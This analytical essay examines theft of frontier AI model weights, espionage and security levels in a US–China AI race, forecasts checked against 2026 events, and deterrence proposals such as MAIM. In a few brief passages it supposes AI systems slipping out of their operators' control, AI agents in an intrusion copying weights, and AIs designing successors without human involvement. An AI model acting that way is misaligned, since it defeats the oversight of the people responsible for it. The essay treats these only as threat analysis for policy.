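Some of the estimates come from two polls. At a workshop on AI security in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 participants answered questions about theft and defence. Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Seventeen agreed that no company would achieve SL5 for its weights without government help and a legal requirement or strong incentive. Fifteen doubted that a government could bring a whole developer to SL5 within six months, even if it spent more than $100 billion on AI security.

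Twenty-one of the 27 participants agreed, but that 78% is the share who agreed, not the probability of theft. A participant who thought theft 55% likely and one who thought it 99% likely would both have agreed. People who attend such workshops are probably better informed about the threat than most, and more worried about it.

In January 2025 ten people in an online session gave numerical estimates:

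- **Spies:** a 51% chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the project tried to avoid this. For a Chinese project the figure was 32%.
- **Detection:** a 47% chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027.
- **Response:** a 33% chance that the government would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months of learning that China had stolen a model with a perfect score on Cybench, a set of hacking problems.
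- **Defence:** a 42% chance that a computing cluster the size of Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, would meet SL5 before 2028.

Dean's assumption about individual employees provides a check on the first figure, 51%. If each of 200 people independently has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one spy is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. A 51% chance implies a rate of about 0.36% per person. The two rates are consistent if careful selection keeps out a little over a quarter of the spies, which seems a modest requirement. At the 1% rate that Dean assumes for 2026, the chance of at least one spy would be 87%.

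Dean raised the estimates for detection and defence because the scenario has faster AI progress and more government involvement than the participants may have expected. The scenario therefore includes two events that the group had thought slightly less likely than not. If those events were independent, the group's estimates would imply about a 19% chance of both happening. They probably aren't independent, since a government that discovers a theft has more reason to pay for better security. The scenario is one possibility that its writers chose, and the ten participants' answers don't amount to a prediction that it will happen.

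### Would a successful thief stop at one?

Some readers objected that a state able to steal Agent-2 would try to steal the next model too. One of the scenario's authors replied that this was very plausible, and that choosing to include only one theft had been a toss-up. He gave two main reasons for the choice. The company and the government could quickly make a second theft harder and slower to prepare. China would also be only two or three months behind during 2027, so it would gain too little from another theft to justify the added difficulty and time.

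The second reason looks weak. By August 2027 in the story, AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 25 times as fast as it would be without AI. Two months at that pace equals about four years of ordinary progress, which would be well worth stealing. Some Chinese officials propose trying again that month. Banerjee's argument that unreleased models are the most valuable to a thief also applies, because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself.

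The first reason is better, but it holds only if the United States notices the first theft. The ten people polled put the chance of it noticing within a month at 47%. If nobody noticed, OpenBrain would have less reason to tighten its security, and China could try the same route again. A researcher who had commented on a draft of the scenario thought China would probably have stolen at least the results of a later model's reinforcement learning. The researcher had lost confidence in limits on outgoing data because developers were moving towards smaller models, trained with more reinforcement learning, that would take less time to copy.

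The same researcher pointed out that the forecast ignored distillation. Since then, distillation has become the best-documented way Chinese developers learn from American models. Distillers would have had trouble reaching OpenBrain's unreleased models, but they could have used the ones it sold to customers. The forecast therefore probably underestimated how much China could gain without stealing the weights.

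### The forecast for 2026 against events

| | Forecast for mid- to late 2026 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Security of US weights | Level 3.3 | At or just below level 3 at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to press reports |
| Security of US insights | Level 2.4 | No comparable public rating |
| Insiders leaking to China | 20 | None confirmed |
| Chinese AI research | The state begins merging it | No sign of a merger by August |
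| Security of Chinese weights | Level 3.4 | Some leading developers publish their weights |
| Chinese lag | About six months | About four months on one index in August |
| Size of frontier weights | 8 terabytes | Unknown for the leading US models |
| Speed-up of AI research | 2 times | Probably less |

The forecast of US security was close. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Reuters couldn't verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at level 3 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, 2026). Anthropic conceded in August that its measures couldn't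 counter sophisticated insiders or states using advanced techniques.

These people may not have applied Dean's two-month test, so the difference between 3.3 and "just below 3" doesn't mean much. Either figure supports the forecast's practical conclusion that a determined Chinese operation would have a good chance of getting the weights.

The figure of 20 compromised employees is much harder to judge, because the public record would look much the same whether American developers employed 20 careful spies or none. A November round-up in Mint's *AI national security threat* cites two insider cases, involving Linwei Ding and the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder, but prosecutors have not shown that either man passed secrets to China.

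The clearest forecasting error concerns China. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague conclude that the Chinese government has apparently not "woken up" in the way they predicted, since they would probably have heard if it had merged the country's AI projects. In the story, Chinese intelligence plans the theft as part of a national push to catch up. China could still steal weights without such a push, but it might assign fewer people to the job. The forecast of how well Chinese developers would secure their weights was also wrong for those that publish their models, such as Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes in the format Dean uses.

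American models' hacking ability may be ahead of Dean's forecast. Dean expected that in December 2026 the best AI would solve half of the hacking tasks that take five top professionals five hours. According to Free Press Journal, US officials revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking certain encryption standards. Finding a weakness in an encryption standard normally takes experts far longer than five hours, though it is a different skill from breaking into a network. Dean also expected Chinese models to be somewhat worse at hacking. The forecasting group Sentinel reported that British and American government testers found in July that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models in preliminary tests.

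AI progress overall has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put it at about 65% of the predicted pace in February, and the August update put it at 70 to 90%. An independent count in April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), listed 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and nine as not yet testable. The August update also gives Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubles the speed of coding at leading companies. Research as a whole has probably sped up less, because coding is only part of it.

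If the theft were delayed in proportion, counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025, it would happen between about April and November 2027. The absence of a theft in February 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against the forecast. In a note added in November 2025, the writers explained that when they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

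### Aschenbrenner's prediction of a leak

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier prediction whose deadline, June 2026, has now passed. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024, he wrote that American developers would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. In one place he wrote only that the leak "may well" happen if security did not improve.

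Aschenbrenner was mainly thinking of methods that would let AI keep improving after developers ran short of text to train on, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. He expected these insights to be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He argued that thousands of people had access to them, and that companies did almost nothing to check those people's backgrounds or limit what each could see. In his view, a Chinese company could hire someone who knew the secrets, or a spy could overhear them at a party in San Francisco.

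Public evidence shows that security remained well below what would stop theft by a state, so the condition was met. Chinese developers also stayed close behind American ones and quickly adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first released o1. A leak could have produced that result, but so could independent work or close study of OpenAI's product. DeepSeek published an account of how it trained R1, which is some evidence of real research but doesn't show where every idea came from.

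*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) doesn't grade the prediction of a leak. It marks as wrong Aschenbrenner's expectation that open models would fade and secret algorithms would give the United States a durable advantage, because Chinese open models were only three to six months behind. That verdict is a little harsh, since Aschenbrenner expected a few American companies to be far ahead unless their secrets leaked. The small gap could mean either that the secrets mattered less than he thought or that China obtained them. The scorecard acknowledges that distillation makes it harder to tell why the gap is small.

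The lack of a confirmed leak is only weak evidence that no leak happened. Suppose someone thought in 2024 that a leak was 70% likely, and that a leak would have a 10% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower that person's estimate only to 68%. If the chance of exposure were 50%, the estimate would fall to 54%. The lower chance of exposure is more realistic, because secrets can leak in a conversation at a party, which leaves no file transfer to trace.

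Even complete access to Chinese intelligence files couldn't fully settle the matter yet, because nobody can be sure which breakthroughs were key until someone builds AGI.

### Scoring an event that may stay secret

Thefts can stay secret, so forecasting sites ask whether they will be publicly confirmed. Metaculus' *Will the Hugging Face incident swarm be confirmed* (2026) asks whether anyone will confirm before 2027 that the AI agents in the July intrusion copied out any of OpenAI's weights. Fourteen forecasters put the chance at 7%. A prediction-market question, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, also depends on a public accusation before 2030.

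If we ignore false confirmations, the chance that a theft is confirmed is the chance that it happened multiplied by the chance that it becomes known in time. A forecaster could reach 7% by giving a 10% chance that the agents had taken weights and a 70% chance that a theft would be confirmed. Another could reach the same figure with a 70% chance of theft and a 10% chance of confirmation. The forecast is useful to a company worried about headlines, but much less useful to a government deciding how well to protect weights.

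If thefts are common but rarely exposed, such questions also reward forecasters who always predict "no confirmed theft". One remedy is to judge forecasts long after the event, for example by asking in 2026 whether historians in 2050 will conclude that a state stole frontier weights before 2030. The public learned about the atomic spy Ted Hall only after half a century, so even 2050 might be too early. Forecasters would also get feedback too late to improve.

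*AI 2027* can be checked earlier because it predicts intermediate steps that outsiders can partly observe, such as security levels, staff access and government involvement. If those predictions hold, the theft becomes more believable. China might still decide against it, judging that the risk of retaliation outweighs the gain.

### A stolen model as a test of government

A scenario can also be useful without a date or a probability. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues imagined a theft of model weights to look for weaknesses in the US government's ability to respond.

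In their scenario, an American developer has a model that makes its research ten times as fast. The company decides to pause development for at least a few months because its safeguards aren't ready. Intelligence agencies see signs that foreign states know about the model. While the company is still discussing what to do, one of those states steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build more powerful ones. The thief may then lose control of the AI. If it keeps control, it can use the AI to attack other countries.

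Wasil and colleagues found few good options after such a theft because nobody can take back the stolen weights, so they concentrated on what a government could do with some warning. It could order a lockdown of the data centre, put diplomatic pressure on the suspected thief or disrupt the attackers' own computers.

Each of these measures depends on information reaching the right people. Under the rules of the time, a developer that noticed a dangerous ability in a model outside a formal safety test didn't have to report it. A junior official who heard about the problem might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might not understand why faster AI research threatened national security. Wasil and colleagues' recommendations included regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by specialists, government auditors inside the companies and emergency drills.

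In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order by President Biden that had set the reporting requirements. His administration later created its own framework for AI models but had not published it by mid-October 2026. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

Other gaps seem to remain. A November proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), says developers still police themselves and calls for independent examiners inside the companies, much like the auditors Wasil and colleagues wanted. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the government must treat developers' security as its own responsibility, not as a private business decision. The government may have secret plans that would answer some of these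 criticisms, but company staff would still need to know whom to call.

The situation Wasil and colleagues imagined has become more realistic. OpenAI paused a large training run in August 2026, and the leading companies still can't reliably keep out a capable state. A pause gives a thief more time to steal the best existing model before a better one replaces it. A government that wants a developer to pause should therefore first help the developer secure its weights.

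## Arguments about whether espionage makes a race more dangerous

Protecting a developer's secrets makes a race safer only if theft would have made it more dangerous. Assadi, who studied the Manhattan Project's spies for lessons about AI, argues that it probably would:

1. Espionage shortens the leader's lead, makes competitors more hostile and spreads knowledge of rivals' projects.
2. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, disaster is most likely when enmity is high, the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is only slightly ahead.
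3. If real AI races resemble the model, espionage therefore raises the risk.

On this view, preventing espionage may be worthwhile even for people who don't care which project wins.

### Testing the premises

The claim that espionage shortens leads has the best support. A leader usually has little to learn from competitors behind it, so spies mostly help laggards. But a shorter lead is not always more dangerous. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a very hostile laggard takes fewer risks once it catches up. Assadi accepts this effect but expects the extra hostility that espionage causes to outweigh it.

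Their worked example only partly supports that judgement. With the laggard one level behind and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 6.7%. If a theft closes the gap and the scandal raises enmity to 0.9, the risk is almost unchanged at 6.8%. The risk rises sharply, to 41%, only if the theft fails and the scandal still raises enmity to 0.9.

A commenter on Assadi's essay doubted that a spy scandal would raise enmity that much, since even allies spy on each other. The commenter thought hostility in such a race would come mainly from each side's wish to own the result, or its belief that the other side's AI would be terrible. Assadi replied that governments expect some spying and hardly react to it, but that an unsuspected spy in a very sensitive post can do serious harm to relations. The discovery in 1946 that Alan Nunn May had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, for example, may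 have reduced the chance of putting nuclear weapons under international control.

Both views can be right, because enmity in these models means how much competitors care about who wins, not how angry they are. A scandal might barely change enmity in this sense and still ruin a negotiation. But scandals don't always ruin negotiations. US and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, after months of public accusations.

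The claim about knowledge is weaker because, in the Armstrong model, public knowledge of capabilities makes some races more dangerous and others safer. The commenter also saw a contradiction in wanting both a confident leader and no spying, since a leader without intelligence on its rivals can't know that it is ahead.

Assadi answered that competitors could know roughly how capable each other's systems were while keeping their techniques secret, and that nobody would then need spies to measure the lead. The commenter asked how anyone could arrange such disclosure and make it honest and credible. Commercial releases provide some of this information, because anyone can test a model that is on sale. But a leader deciding how much time it has for safety work mostly needs to know about its rivals' unreleased models.

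The commenter's broadest objection was that race models omit most of what a desperate competitor could do. A government that thought a rival was about to win might start a war or cut off the rival's resources, and a company might get its own government to restrict a competitor. Leaving out even one such move could make a model badly misleading. Another reader replied that such radical scepticism would rule out almost any guess about the future. The commenter answered that the scepticism applied to game theory, which they considered unusually brittle, and not to every kind of evidence. Assadi found the objection interesting but was unsure whether it was correct.

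The objection is strong here because an attack on the leader is one of the omitted moves. If rivals who can't steal are more likely to attack, preventing espionage could make a race more dangerous.

### A dilemma for the leader

*The Manhattan Trap* grants two assumptions made by supporters of a US race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states understand this. On these assumptions, the United States gains little by racing if rivals can steal from its project, but if they can't, they may launch a limited attack on its data centres and chip factories rather than accept permanent military inferiority.

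The paper considers three ways out and rejects them all:

- **Rivals might not understand what is at stake.** In that case they aren't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- **The United States might hide its progress.** That would be very hard, because rivals could monitor the project's energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers.
- **Rivals might think they could still win.** They would then have less reason to attack, but only in a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

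Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The possibility of theft would then reduce the risk of such a war.

A leader might look for a level of security between perfect and useless. Suppose it needs a six-month lead to test its systems properly, and its rival would attack if the lead exceeded eight months. A leader 12 months ahead could satisfy both conditions if leaks cut its lead to seven months. If the rival would tolerate only a four-month lead, no amount of leakage would satisfy both.

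Even where a suitable level exists, a leader would struggle to achieve it, because a theft of weights can remove most of a lead at once, while a failed attempt removes none of it. In the example, a 50% chance of a theft that removed ten months would give an average lead of seven months, but the actual lead would be either 12 months or two, neither of which is safe.

The acceptable range may also shrink over time. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in capability, and rivals would tolerate only smaller leads. Partial security therefore looks most promising while progress is fairly steady, and less so near the point where *The Manhattan Trap* predicts an attack.

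Their own solution is an agreement not to build superintelligence. They call the choice a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would need to be more than one in two.

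The result therefore depends heavily on how attractive winning looks. RAND has built a deliberately neutral model of the same choice that compares the perceived benefits of moving first with the perceived risks.

In a trust dilemma, a spy who truthfully reports that a rival is holding back makes it easier for the spy's own side to hold back too. Inspectors could provide the same reassurance, but they might also learn military secrets, which is a common reason states avoid arms control. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that this problem should be manageable because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. It notes that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

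### Spying as part of deterrence

*The Manhattan Trap* proposes to prevent a race by agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies at first on threats, and gives spies a central part in them. States would watch each other's AI projects and sabotage any that looked like a bid for dominance. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to make such a bid. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

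The responses would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and then to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. States would build data centres away from cities to limit casualties. They could later supplement espionage with agreed inspections, and sabotage with jointly controlled off-switches.

The plan makes conflicting demands on developers' security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says security must be strong enough to stop models from spreading to terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other's dangerous projects.

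On RAND's scale, that probably means about level 3, which is roughly where press reports place OpenAI and Anthropic. But the companies did not choose that level to stabilise relations with China, and an agency that can get in to look at a model may also be able to copy it.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring a rival is hard to separate from stealing from it, since a spy sent to find out whether a new training method works may also steal the method. The article also doubts that spies could see enough. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but new algorithms may matter as much, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival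 crossed it.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack a harmless project, or it might miss a new kind of model and respond too late. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to plant evidence that understates its progress.

False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Suppose also that its opponent's spies would detect a real bid 80% of the time and would wrongly report one 10% of the time when there was none. A report of a bid would then be correct only about 30% of the time (0.04/0.135). A government that attacked after every report would usually be attacking a project that posed no immediate threat.

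In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan is circular. The plan calls for states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish a forbidden activity if it needs the inspections to detect that activity. It could threaten to sabotage something else, such as a rival's ordinary AI services, but that would be closer to blackmail.

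MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Even the Stuxnet computer worm, a famous success, probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier copy of the model. MIRI therefore suggests forbidding something easier to observe, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. That would also stop a good deal of useful AI development.

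In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI progress with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable and usually easy to trace. They also question whether one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others, partly because China could probably steal a leading model. A commenter replied that stealing weights is arguably a form of "maiming", since it narrows the gap. If so, theft could be a much less violent substitute for an attack.

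Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the critics that many of these dangers come from the race itself, and that states would misread each other and fear sudden breakthroughs even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They suggest a fairly specific trigger for sabotage, a large fleet of AIs designing its successors without human involvement, and expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, but no rival has tested the threshold.

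This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it is less convincing on whether MAIM reduces it. Governments might well consider sabotage anyway, but a standing threat to attack on uncertain evidence could make it harder for them to wait for better information. The plan may also get worse over time. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better cybersecurity could make covert sabotage impossible and leave missiles as the only threat. The danger would be greater if a state had hidden its most advanced project, because its rival might fire at the wrong data centre.

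### The case for a secure lead

Aschenbrenner draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fears. In Situational Awareness, he argues that a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, but that a lead of one or two months would leave no time for safety, because a small delay could mean military defeat.

He worries most that a model able to automate AI research will be stolen just before such models start improving each other rapidly. China could use the stolen model immediately, even if it had been far behind. China might skip safety precautions to get ahead, and the United States would feel forced to do the same. Even if the United States still won, it would have run enormous risks.

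Aschenbrenner also responds to the objection that strict security would slow American developers too much. He compares working at 90% speed and keeping a lead with letting rivals steal everything. A single company may not want to accept a 10% slowdown that its domestic competitors avoid, but the country would benefit if every company did.

The comparison is too stark, since a developer would never lose everything to thieves or stop all of them. Nobody has measured how much security slows research, but a 10% slowdown seems tolerable. It would set a leader back about 1.2 months a year, so a seven-month lead would last almost six years against a rival moving at the leader's normal pace. With a 30% slowdown, the lead would be gone in about two years.

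The argument also assumes that the leader would spend its extra time on safety. Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous development fits this assumption, because it applies only while the company has a significant lead. During the Cold War, however, the United States kept adding missiles after it learned that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union. Even if security preserves a leader's extra time, the leader may use it to get further ahead.

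Others doubt that any lead would last long enough to matter. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises governments that drop safety rules to win an AI race, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. This is a good reason not to give up lasting safeguards for a temporary advantage, but a poor reason to neglect security, because theft and distillation may have helped narrow the gap. A gap in test scores can also shrink because both countries' models are approaching the maximum score.

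### What secrecy costs

Strong security requires secrecy, which tends to outlast its original purpose and can create risks of its own. If a developer hides a model, outside researchers can't look for its faults, and if it hides what it has learned about controlling such models, other developers may repeat its mistakes. Assadi points to the early Cold War, when the United States built a large thermonuclear arsenal without seriously studying the catastrophic risks of using it.

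A developer that wants to publish its safety findings and keep the rest secret can't always separate the two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models more useful as well as better behaved, so publishing an improvement to it can speed up a careless competitor. Findings about how to test a model for dangerous behaviour are usually easier to share, because they do less to speed up a competitor.

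Background checks can harm the developers that take them most seriously. If a careful company turns away talented people because of their nationality or family ties, a less careful competitor can hire them. Assadi also warns of racist and xenophobic bias. The case of Qian Xuesen shows that acting on unproven suspicions can help a rival. Still, foreign governments may put pressure on their citizens, so a developer can't ignore foreign ties. Monitoring what each person does with sensitive files would exclude fewer innocent people than rejecting whole groups, but it would catch a spy later, perhaps after the theft.

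The most secure project might also concentrate the most power. Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert who estimates that, even after a private company carried out a crash security programme, China could probably steal the company's AGI model weights if it made this its top priority. The expert says that reducing the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project.

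Such a project would give very few people enormous power. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that whoever controlled a superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign armies could also overpower domestic opponents, which would make a coup much easier. Because a racing project would develop the system quickly and in secret, the public and its representatives would have little chance to set limits first. Strict compartments would also mean that fewer employees knew enough to recognise an abuse and report it. Concentrating the work in a few secure places would make it easier for a rival to destroy.

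The harm from secrecy depends greatly on what is kept secret. A developer can protect its weights and still tell the public what a model can do, how it behaved in tests and who controls it. Secrecy about techniques affects more researchers, and secrecy about a project's existence or progress prevents nearly all outside scrutiny. The case for protecting weights is therefore much stronger than the case for keeping everything secret.

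### Making defeat less frightening

In 2026 several RAND researchers proposed ways to reduce the danger of the race without relying on a large lead or on threats of sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to advance through many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would give one country total dominance. He suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States learn as much as possible about China's.

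Intelligence agencies would have an easier task under this plan than under MAIM, because a report that China is slightly behind or ahead doesn't need to be exact if nobody intends to start a war over it. But Mazarr also wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its own AI infrastructure. If China did the same, both countries might end up with worse information than they have now, even if each tried harder to learn about the other.

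Mazarr emphasizes resilience most, the ability to withstand attacks, accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends that the United States prepare for rivals' advanced AI instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats the competition as a marathon in which a country's success depends on its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

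If these measures worked, a country would have less to fear from a rival's success, which in the race models means lower enmity. A theft that shortened the country's lead would be less likely to make it abandon safety precautions, and a rival that failed to steal its secrets would have less reason to attack. However, the plans depend on defences keeping up with AI. If superintelligence arrived suddenly and could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, resilience might not be enough, and the dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* would return.
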